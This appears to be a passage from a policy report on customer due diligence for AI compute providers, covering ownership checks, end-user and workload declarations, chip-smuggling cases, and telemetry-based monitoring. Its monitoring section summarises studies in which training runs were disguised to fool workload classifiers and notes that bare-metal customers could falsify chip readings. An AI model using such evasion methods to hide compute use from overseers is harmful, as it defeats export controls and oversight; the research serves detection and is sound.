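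Singapore keeps a central register of the people who control companies, but only public authorities can use it. A provider can buy a company's public filings and see its direct shareholders. If one of them is a company in a more secretive country, the provider may be unable to find out who controls it. Official records can also be wrong about simpler facts, such as which country a company is in. The US government listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia on the Entity List, but Malaysian officials say that no such company exists in their country and that it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

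Providers will have to get most ownership information from the customer. They can ask for a chart of the whole ownership chain, share registers for each company in it, audited accounts and a list of large creditors, and then check these against the payments they receive. Lawyers do similar work when one company buys another.

### What an ownership check adds for different customers

For a company whose shares trade on a major stock exchange, the duty to identify beneficial owners adds almost nothing. Such companies must disclose their large shareholders, and FATF lets banks rely on that disclosure instead of identifying the owners themselves. The location of the headquarters is also rarely in doubt. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but it is plainly run from Hangzhou. It is harder to recognise that an unfamiliar name such as Apex belongs to Alibaba.

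The duty to identify beneficial owners can add most for private companies, because public sources may not name their owners. It is most useful for new companies, subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and customers whose money comes from an unexplained source. If a customer hides its owner well, the provider may at least learn that it cannot verify part of the ownership chain, and it can ask for an explanation before committing any chips.

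The owner's name would be more useful if the provider also recorded who finances the customer and on what terms. For compute, the source of a customer's money may be more useful to know than the exact size of a shareholding. None of the percentage tests would have identified Apex as important to Speedmatrix, but a list of creditors with claims on more than, say, a quarter of the customer's equipment would have.

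Knowing who owns an intermediary does little to identify who will use the chips. A reseller with an independent and honest Singapore owner can rent every machine to a company from China, while a Chinese-owned reseller may serve only Indonesian hospitals. The 2026 remote access rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, so going through a reseller does not remove the need for a licence.

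For intermediaries, a duty to identify end users would therefore add more than an ownership check would. Megaspeed would have been asked to name its end user, which journalists needed internal documents to identify. It might have lied, but a false answer would have had to be consistent with billions of dollars in deposits from an Alibaba company, and it would have given investigators a specific statement to disprove.

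Intermediaries have reasonable objections. They want to keep their customer lists from suppliers, and they may have thousands of small customers who come and go each week. A rule could protect the lists by letting an independent auditor hold the names, and reduce the work by covering only end users above a certain size. If the cut-off were 100 chips, an intermediary with 4,000 chips could have at most 40 such customers at any one time. The intermediary would still have to add up accounts that belong to the same group, or a large user could stay below the cut-off by dividing its order.

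The rule also needs to define where the chain ends. A sensible definition of the end user is the organisation that can start and stop the work, choose the software and keep the results. That would exclude someone who asks a chatbot a question, because the developer decides which model runs on the chips. A laboratory that rents directly and trains its own models is both the customer and the end user, so the duty would add nothing. Speedmatrix's end user may have been Alibaba, which the provider could have checked by asking who held the administrator accounts.

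## The declared purpose of the workload

The declared purpose of a workload is the customer's own account of what the chips are for. A provider can ask for it once it knows who will use them. The provider's sales team usually hears an answer before the contract is signed, so a legal duty to collect one helps only if it produces something better than a note in the sales file. The precision of the answer matters a great deal, because a vague statement can hardly be false.

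### From a category to a testable statement

Suppose again that an AI developer rents 4,000 B200 chips for three years. It could describe its plans at any of these levels:

| Precision | Example | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "AI training" | Almost nothing, if the customer trains any model at all |
| Project description | "Training a language model for Indonesian banks" | A customer with no banking clients or AI staff, or an order far too large for the project |
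| Testable statement | "From 1 March, 3,500 chips will train one 70-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens. The other 500 will serve our existing model." | The provider's records of dates, chip hours and patterns of use |

The provider can test the last statement before a single chip runs. A token is a word or part of a word, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The model would therefore need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 3,500 B200s perform about 3.15 × 10¹⁸ operations per second:

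6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.15 × 10¹⁸ = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

If the customer wants those chips for four months to train this one model, it is asking for about five times the computation it has described. It may have a good reason, such as experiments or failed runs, but the provider can now ask what the extra computation is for.

Most proposals would require less precision. Egan and Heim wanted only a general description. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list the intended end use among the facts a chip exporter should collect, but their examples are all categories: "AI model training, cloud services, data analytics". They also propose a separate end-use declaration, in which the customer would state its line of business, intended workloads and regions of deployment, and acknowledge which uses the law prohibits.

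In some declarations, the customer only promises not to do certain things. One of the January 2026 licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) is that US end-use controls do not prohibit the transaction. Machine data can rarely contradict such a promise, because a model that helps design missiles may draw the same power as one that helps design bicycles.

### What the signer of an end-use certificate promises

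Export control officials have relied on declarations of purpose for decades. In an end-use certificate, a buyer states how it will use the goods and promises to keep to that use. People often call the document an end-user certificate when the main concern is who receives the goods.

One US version is Form BIS-711, which the purchaser and the final recipient both sign. They describe their business and say whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into a product or resell them. They certify that the facts are true and promise not to resell or re-export the goods in a way that contradicts the form. They also promise to tell the exporter promptly if the facts or their intentions change.

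US export regulations treat such statements as continuing in effect, so a signer who changes plans and does not report the change can break the law even if the original answer was honest. The regulations also cover false statements that reach the government through someone else, such as the exporter. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Officials can check a certificate before they approve a licence or after the goods arrive. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the site, looks for the goods, compares serial numbers and asks the staff what they use the goods for.

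### How reliable the certificates have been

The arms trade has the longest record of false certificates. In December 2000, a UN panel of experts described a shipment of 68 tons of Ukrainian weapons that landed in Burkina Faso in March 1999. The head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard had signed a certificate saying the weapons were for the country's defence ministry, but within weeks of their arrival aircraft had carried them on to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo.

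Ukraine could have confirmed that signature and still sent the weapons to the wrong place, because an authentic document does not show that the signer will keep the promise. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, reviewed several exporting countries in its 2008 yearbook and found that they put most of their effort into checks before licensing and seldom verified delivery or monitored the weapons afterwards.

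The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows up on some exports of civilian goods with military uses. It carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. But it receives roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, so most licensed exports get no visit. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

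In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 7,680 licences that the Commerce Department had approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. It found that officials had made post-shipment verification visits for 428 of them, about 6%. During these visits, officials frequently did not check whether the buyer was meeting the licence conditions, and they often lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers did not know what the conditions were.

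Officials also need the foreign government's permission to visit. In October 2022, after long delays to checks in China, BIS announced a policy for cases where a government prevented a check. After 60 days, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days, on the Entity List. That December, it removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because it had completed its checks on them. The threat of losing access to US goods seems to have persuaded China to allow the checks.

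Inspectors can be deceived even when they get into a site. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The real servers had allegedly left for China before the inspectors came, and the alleged conspirators had replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

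The strongest check on an end-use certificate is an inspector counting servers to confirm where they are. A compute provider already knows where the chips in its own building are, and counting them doesn't reveal what they compute. Inspection therefore does little to verify the purpose of a cloud workload.

### What smugglers allegedly lied about

Several chip smuggling cases turn on false statements to suppliers:

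- In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation, in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. They had allegedly misled suppliers about who would end up with the equipment.
- In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California company that had bought servers from Super Micro. ALX had allegedly said that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. A US export control officer could not confirm that the goods had reached Singapore, and the supposed customer was not at its listed address.
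- In October 2025, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers.
- In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged front company was Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, which had never handled a real estate transaction.

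The Singapore case shows why a written statement is legally useful. The alleged offence is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors do not have to prove where every chip went.

Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, which only works if the seller wants to find a mismatch. The Florida case looks easy to catch this way, since a company with an estate agent's name has no obvious need for advanced AI chips, but one of the people charged ran the electronics company that allegedly supplied them.

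In all these cases, the lies or alleged lies were about the goods, who would receive them or where they would go. None of the cases depended on what the chips would compute. The cases are good evidence that people sign false statements when enough money is involved, but they don't show much about how often cloud customers would lie about their workloads, or how often anyone would notice.

### When BIS stopped taking chip designers at their word

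In January 2025, BIS concluded that some chip designers' descriptions of their own products were too unreliable to accept. These designers are customers of foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. Whether a foundry needed an export licence depended on how powerful the chip was, and the foundry largely had to take the designer's word for that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. But BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits. A designer could order a chip just below 50 billion and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Contracts could prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, and even that analysis might not have shown whether the final product would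 exceed the limits. BIS called the risk of misrepresentation "not hypothetical".

The best-known case involved Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese technology company. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of its AI processors and found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a fellow at the Washington think tank, treats the chip's diversion to Huawei as an example of the weakness BIS wanted to fix.

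Under the new rule, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip if the foundry makes it with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. The exporter can overcome the presumption with a statement from a designer who is approved by BIS or meets its criteria. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished chip's transistor count is below a limit, which ranges from 30 to 40 billion depending on the chip's memory and the year of export.

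The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. BIS still accepts statements, but it is stricter about who makes them and ties them to facts that others can measure. Morrison Foerster explains that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways some designers can overcome the presumption, depending on where they are located or where their parent company is headquartered.

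This approach also restricts harmless products. CSIS points out that a foundry might be unable to export an ordinary chip because it cannot get a reliable statement about the chip's performance.

For a compute provider, the comparable facts are the number of chips and how they are networked. A similar rule for cloud services might treat anyone with 4,000 tightly connected chips as training a large AI model until a trusted party confirms otherwise. Customers would then gain less from declaring a false purpose, but those with other large workloads, such as weather services, would have to prove what they were running.

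### Recommendations or a language model?

The 2026 remote access rule mostly avoids the problem because it applies according to the amount of computing power and where the customer's parent company is based. But under its exception for commercial recommender systems, whether the data center's supplier needs a licence depends on the customer's purpose.

A cloud provider cannot tell from the hardware whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model, and the two kinds of model have become more alike. Traditional recommender systems rely heavily on very large lookup tables that describe users and items, while language models mostly multiply matrices. But *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), a paper from Meta, describes recommender models with up to 1.5 trillion parameters that use ideas from language models. Their quality kept improving with more training computation,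 up to roughly the amount used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media platform that PaleBlueDot's South Korean site is meant to serve, has done both kinds of work. In 2024 its researchers published NoteLLM, which adapts Meta's language model Llama 2 to recommend posts. In 2025 the company released dots.llm1, a general-purpose language model that uses 14 billion of its 142 billion parameters for each token. Xiaohongshu trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens, which took about 9.4 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb. A cluster of 758 H200s, just over the limit in the 2026 rule, could complete that training in about 36 days.

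Comparing Xiaohongshu's declaration with its line of business would not help a provider verify it, because either kind of work would fit that business. There is no sign, however, that the company would misstate its plans.

The declaration also has to be precise. If BIS counts only the chips doing work outside the exception, a customer with 10,000 H200s would cross the limit by using 758 of them, less than 8%, for a language model. It could still truthfully say that its chips are "mainly" for recommendations.

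### How a provider could test the recommender claim

A provider could begin by asking which app or website the system serves and how much traffic it has. Suppose the app has 100 million daily users who each load 50 screens of recommendations a day, and filling each screen takes a trillion operations. The app needs 5 × 10²¹ operations a day, or an average of about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ per second. If the customer allows for twice that at busy times and gets 25% of each H200's peak 16-bit speed, it needs about 470 chips.

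The customer would then need to explain an order for 4,000 chips. It might also be training its recommender models, or each screen might take 10 trillion operations, which would raise the requirement to about 4,700 chips. The calculation can therefore reveal that a customer has greatly exaggerated its needs, but it cannot detect a diversion of 8%.

Other questions are harder to answer falsely:

- **Where does the user data come from?** A recommender needs a steady supply of records about what people view and buy. China generally requires a government security assessment before a company sends abroad personal data on more than a million people in a year. An app serving users in China from a South Korean data center would probably need one, and the provider could ask for proof.
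- **What goes into the model, and what comes out?** A recommender system should return a ranked list of items from a catalogue. If it can also write essays for outside users, the exception looks doubtful.
- **Who will run the work?** The provider could ask for the administrators' job titles and compare them with the company's published research or job advertisements.
- **Will other work run separately?** The customer could agree to put any language model training on other chips, under another account, where the provider can count it.

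Asking what a system outputs is more useful than asking whether it contains a language model. NoteLLM contains one, but a provider could reasonably treat it as part of a recommender system if it only helps to choose posts. BIS could disagree, so the provider would be wise to ask BIS before installing thousands of chips.

A customer that runs a large recommender system could give good answers to all these questions and still use some of its chips for something else. The provider would later have to compare the answers with machine records.

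### What critics get right

A fair criticism of declarations is that the customers who matter most will lie. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as "low" in effectiveness, the bottom of their scale. A sophisticated group could set up or buy a company whose business would justify heavy computing. Because a customer can falsify its own records, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited auditors with local knowledge. They still consider the method best suited to places with a lower risk of diversion, or to use as one check among several.

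Heavy penalties for inaccurate declarations could lead honest customers to write less informative ones, because their plans change. A developer that signs a three-year contract cannot know which model it will train in the third year. If every change meant paperwork or a risk of prosecution, its lawyers would declare a purpose broad enough never to need amending, such as "AI development and related activities."

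Some workloads are also hard to label. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Much of the computation goes into running the model, although the purpose is to train it. An AI laboratory may run this training on the same cluster it uses for experiments, safety tests and serving customers.

Precise declarations would also reveal trade secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models. A customer has good reason not to tell a competitor the size and start date of its next training run. The customer could instead give the details to an independent auditor and let the provider see only the number of chips and the dates.

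### What a false answer is still good for

A declaration can be useful even if the customer lies. If a company says it will run only a recommender system and then trains a language model, the provider can end the contract for breaking that promise, without arguing about what the customer originally meant. Under export law, investigators may also be able to charge the company for the false statement. This threat is weaker against a shell company with no assets and a director who works for hundreds of other companies.

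Under BIS guidance, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, a company may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. The provider must also treat an implausible answer as a warning and follow up. If a customer with 50 employees and no app says it needs 4,000 chips for recommendations, filing the signed form will not protect the provider.

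Declarations probably help most with careless customers. Before signing a declaration, someone at the company has to find out what the engineers intend to do, and may discover that the plan needs a licence. The buyers in the 2004 audit who did not know their licence conditions might have complied if someone had shown them the conditions.

### When the answer is worth collecting

When a famous AI laboratory declares its purpose as "AI training", the declaration adds no information, since everybody already knows that. A statement that a very large run will start on 1 March could be valuable to a government that wants advance notice of frontier models, if it receives the statement before March. An official who cares only about Chinese ownership would learn almost nothing from it, unless the customer wanted to use the recommender exception.

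Even a project description can help when the provider doesn't know a company, because the provider can compare the description with the company's staff, products and funding. An intermediary would truthfully declare its purpose as resale, so the provider would need a description from each of the intermediary's large end users.

The provider also has to be able to use the declaration. If it goes into a compliance folder that the engineers never see, nobody will notice when the work changes. A more useful declaration could start from the specification that the provider's engineers write when they design the cluster, which already covers the number of chips, the network and the type of work. The customer could add dates, sign it and agree to report any change that affects, say, more than 500 chips for over a week. Customers could then run ordinary experiments without reporting them, but a developer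 that moved 3,500 chips from serving a model to training a new one would have to report it.

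## Ongoing monitoring of compute use

If a customer moves its chips to different work without reporting the change, the provider can find out only by monitoring how the customer uses them.

Proposals use the word "monitoring" for three quite different activities. A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses, work out what kind of work the machines are doing, or examine the work itself. Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies and interviews with companies to establish which data providers already collect. The answer differs greatly between the three levels:

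| Level | Data needed | What providers already record | What they would have to begin doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volume:** how much computation? | Type and number of chips, hours, share of peak speed | Chips and hours, for billing | Convert hours into operations and keep a total for each customer |
| **Kind of work:** training, serving a model or something else? | Power draw, chip and memory activity, traffic between machines | Much of it, to keep the machines healthy, though the detail varies | Link the readings to customers, build and test a classifier, and follow up unclear cases |
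| **Content:** which model, which data, for what? | Code, training data, settings, and the model's inputs and outputs | Almost nothing, by design | Inspect customers' files, or let customers prove facts about them |

### How much computing power the customer uses

Avellar and Grunewald give the calculation for volume as:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

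Suppose a customer runs 10,000 B200 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The bill would show 21.6 million chip hours. On older H100 chips, the same hours would yield only about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator would need to know the type of chip as well as the hours to estimate the compute used.

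Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. Large training runs commonly reach 30% to 50%, which would put the customer's total between 5.2 and 8.7 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's chips report a figure called "GPU utilization", but it measures only the share of time the chip is doing something, so it can read 100% while the chip works at a fraction of its peak speed.

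The number of operations also depends on the number format. Some developers do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, for which a B200's peak speed is twice as high. At 40% of that peak, the customer would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations with the same chips and the same bill, crossing the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's compute use. For a theoretical estimate, the provider assumes a utilisation rate, and for an empirical one, it measures activity. The theoretical estimate needs only billing data and is accurate enough to identify the few customers who could be training a very large model. For an empirical estimate, the provider can read counters inside the chips, measure the flow of data to and from their memory, or measure their electricity consumption, although power does not rise in strict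 proportion to computation. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, so only the empirical estimate shows how much computation took place.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that split its training between providers to stay below a threshold would still need a fast cluster at each stage, and each provider could see that from the rate.

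### Provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose using the formula in "compute provisioning audits". For each customer, the provider would compile its records of allocated chips, billing and, where available, utilisation or power draw. It would calculate the operations for each job, add them up and compare the total with the chip hours billed. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a standard rate. Twice a year it would send the totals, with supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor.

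Because these audits expose a lot of commercial information, Avellar and Grunewald would limit them to customers in places with a high risk of prohibited use who exceed a set number of chip hours per quarter. They rate the method "medium" for effectiveness, meaning it provides real assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business one step lower.

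The audits would mainly check the provider. Avellar and Grunewald were considering a possible condition that would limit how much computation foreign cloud companies that buy American chips could supply to certain customers. To hide a breach, a company would have to falsify its usage records and invoices consistently, and the invoices also have to match the money it received.

The 2026 remote access rule, which BIS issued two months later, counts capacity instead. The 10,000 B200s in the example would supply 360 million TPP, or 30 times the limit, even if the customer never switched them on. An auditor checking compliance with that rule would need the records of allocated chips but would not have to calculate operations. With half-yearly reports, the customer could also finish its 90-day run and close its account before anyone outside the provider saw the figures.

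### Why volume is a poor guide to capability

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) attributed the same figure to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The post quoted Kaplan's article as adding that many models used "considerably less", and cited McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training stage. A reply pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

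On these figures, the 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations in the example could be enough to train a model close to the frontier, if the customer had Anthropic's methods and data. A less skilled developer could use the same amount of compute to train a mediocre model, and the provider could not tell the two apart by volume.

A 10²⁶ threshold on each training run would have missed most of the year's new Claude models. The threshold Egan and Heim proposed, on each customer's total use, would still have identified Anthropic, because a leading laboratory rents far more computing power than any one training run needs. Total compute use therefore still helps providers decide which customers to examine, but they cannot judge from it how capable those customers' models are.

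Developers can also improve the performance of a finished model by giving it more computation during inference, when the model is run. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite one such technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order apply to training and place no obligation on inference. A provider that totals all of a customer's computation would include inference, but it would need to know how much of the total went to training and how much to inference.

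### Telling training from other work

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text, which is called inference. In inference, the chip makes only a forward pass, sending data through the model in one direction. In training, it also makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters.

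A large training run also looks distinctive from outside. Heim and colleagues expected it to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that companies often already collect this kind of data to make their services run better.

To use the data for monitoring, a provider would first list the kinds of cluster it rents out that are large enough for frontier training. It would run known workloads on each, record the readings and use them to build a classifier, a program that sorts work into categories. It would then compare the results with what customers declared and have staff look into unclear cases.

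In 2022 research, such classifiers distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report its findings to a regulator. When Ansari reviewed the field in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their work, but two studies have since done so.

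**Readings from the chips.** *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The data come from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

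Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time. They then alternated between devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier, for five rounds. The classifier was right 92% of the time on average against disguises that were new to it. Its worst results, between 43% and 87%, came when the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It did best when several chips worked together, catching at least 99.6% of the disguised training, because the traffic between the chips provides further evidence.

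The last result is encouraging for high-compute customers, who need thousands of chips to work together. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, and a cluster of 10,000 may behave differently because chips fail, restart or wait for data.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than disguise. The classifier mislabelled about 3% of non-training samples as training. Each sample lasted 30 seconds, so a chip would produce 2,880 of them a day and, at that rate, some 88 false alarms. A provider would have to combine the results over many hours and many chips before acting on them. This would remove random errors but not systematic ones, such as repeated false alarms from a customer's weather software that resembles training.

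The method also depends on the readings being genuine. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider controls the system that reports them. But some AI clouds rent out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls nearly all the software and could falsify the chip's reported readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements for cases where the monitor can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

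In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

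Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The improved classifier caught at least 99% of it for three of the four disguises, each of which was new to it. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a customer renting 10,000 chips would in effect pay for thousands of idle ones.

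A probe of this kind would be most valuable where the customer owns the chips and rents only space, because the landlord can otherwise observe little beyond electricity use. But the probe has to be inside the server, on the power supply to each chip, so the landlord would need the tenant's cooperation. Readings for a whole building are much less informative. Ansari notes that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

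Both studies suggest that a provider could probably recognise an undisguised large training run with equipment it already has. They do not show that the provider could tell what the customer is training. Neither study tested whether recommender systems can be distinguished from language models, and the exception in the remote access rule depends on that distinction.

### What the work contains

A provider would have to see the content of a customer's work to learn which model the customer is training, on what data, and whether it has run a particular safety test. Providers design their services so that their staff do not normally see this content. Heim and colleagues explain that providers do not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the system running or to comply with the law.

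Cloud companies do monitor content when they run a model themselves and customers only send it requests. Google, for example, documents a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring for its Vertex AI service, according to Ansari. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such a company could use an automated system that keeps and inspects records only when it detects a specific kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. They think content monitoring of customers who rent the hardware and run their own software may have to wait for advances in confidential computing. Even then, they doubt it would be legally and commercially viable on the necessary scale.

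Confidential computing hides a customer's work from the provider, but it can also let the customer prove facts about that work. The chip produces a signed record of the software it ran, and the customer chooses which facts to reveal. A developer might prove that it ran a required safety test without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

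*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which a customer would declare what it had run and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on a small, secure cluster to see whether they got the same result. Power sensors would check that the declared work accounted for all the computation. Baker and colleagues designed this for agreements between rival states, and it would be a heavy burden for a developer that only wants to rent 4,000 chips. Much of the technology also does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

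Full access would also not reveal what a model will be able to do. Even the developers have to test a model to find out, and a provider's compliance staff could not work it out by reading the training code.

### Mixed work, contracts and several providers

A provider can still measure the volume of an encrypted workload, because it knows which chips it has rented out and how much electricity they use. Contracts may restrict monitoring more than encryption does. A provider may have promised in a five-year contract to use telemetry only for billing and maintenance, and it cannot simply start using the data for something else. Heim and colleagues say that providers would need to set out clearly in their terms of service how they collect, store and use this data. For existing customers, that could require renegotiating the contract or passing a law that overrides it.

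When a laboratory runs several kinds of work on one cluster, a single label would be misleading, so the provider would do better to estimate the share of chip hours that each kind uses. A classifier might still count much of reinforcement learning as inference, because the model is generating outputs, even though the purpose is training.

Ansari reports that classifiers also become less accurate when a customer spreads its training over several providers. Network traffic can help providers detect this, since they measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. If a customer's machines exchange large amounts of data with another company's data center throughout a training run, the machines there may be part of the same run.

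Avellar and Grunewald would add a platform for providers to share information, modelled on the one US banks use to spot suspicious patterns across institutions. This would especially help with volume, since totals are easy to add up. The platform would not cover chips the customer owns.

### The confidentiality objection

Monitoring, like detailed declarations, could give commercially sensitive information to providers that compete with their customers in AI. A competitor could use even coarse telemetry to learn when a developer starts a large training run, how often the run fails and how fast demand for the developer's models is growing. Rahman and Tajdari describe their one-second readings as privacy-preserving, which is true of code and data but not of business plans.

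More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models. If a monitoring system recorded such signals for every customer, its records would be worth stealing.

Providers already hold much of the coarse data, so the main objection is to their analysing it by customer, keeping it longer and showing it to more people. They could limit the damage by collecting only the data the classifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements. A provider could also bar its AI researchers from seeing the results, although customers would have to trust it to enforce the ban.

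Supporters of monitoring have also suggested publishing only aggregate figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their work, sort it into categories and publish each category's share of computing power, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. Dean and Larsen believe that a basic version would be too easy to manipulate, but that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic said it planned to let independent evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

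In both examples, AI companies report on themselves. Aggregation works less well for a compute provider because it has few customers of this size. If a specialist cloud with three large customers reported that training had doubled in October, people in the industry could probably guess which customer was responsible.

Independent auditors suit such a provider better. The auditor could receive the telemetry and tell the provider only whether it matched the customer's declaration. Neither the provider's AI researchers nor the public would learn anything. But as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. An auditor that served several providers would also hold the secrets of several competing laboratories, so it would need excellent security.

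A narrow trigger would reduce the number of customers examined closely. Goemans and colleagues would allow a look at selected records when two signals coincide, such as possibly dangerous content and a sudden rise in inference, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. For a customer that rents hardware and has declared only inference, the trigger could be training on more than 500 chips for over a week. The software would discard all other readings without anyone having to look at them. A trigger this specific would miss activity that nobody had anticipated, but it would be much easier to write into a contract than a general right to monitor.

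### Where monitoring improves on the bill

Billing records are enough for many purposes. For example, a provider can check whether a Chinese-owned customer is above the export limit by counting the chips in the contract. Converting chip hours into operations makes customers easier to compare but gives the provider almost no new information. The useful additions at this level are to measure how much of a take-or-pay contract the customer actually uses and to add up the customer's use across providers, a total no company can calculate alone.

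Classifying the work adds much more, because an invoice for 4,000 chips is the same whether they train a model or serve one. It is also fairly cheap, since the provider already has most of the readings it needs. In the earlier example of a testable declaration, 3,500 chips needed about 23 days to train one model. If the chips were still training after four months, the provider would know that the declaration was incomplete without seeing any code.

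Classification is especially informative when the customer is an intermediary. Suppose an intermediary rents 4,000 chips and says it serves hundreds of small businesses. If traffic between the machines shows that 3,500 of the chips worked on a single job for a month, the intermediary has at least one very large end user, and the provider can ask who it is.

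## Periodic re-verification

Re-verification means updating the identity, ownership and declared purpose recorded in a customer's file and checking them again against outside sources. Providers need to do this because monitoring a customer's machines may reveal a change of workload but will not reveal a new owner.

Bank regulators also treat periodic re-verification as separate from monitoring. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, divides a bank's ongoing follow-up into keeping customer information current and comparing the customer's transactions with what the bank expected.

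A business can update its customer files on fixed dates or whenever something happens that might make them out of date. Most large banks do both.

### The intervals banks use

Article 26(2) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require banks to update their information on higher-risk customers, meaning those subject to enhanced due diligence, at least once a year, and on all other customers at least every five years. The requirement starts on 10 July 2027, according to Mondaq. The law firm HSF Kramer says draft standards would apply the same time limits to files that banks opened before the new rules.

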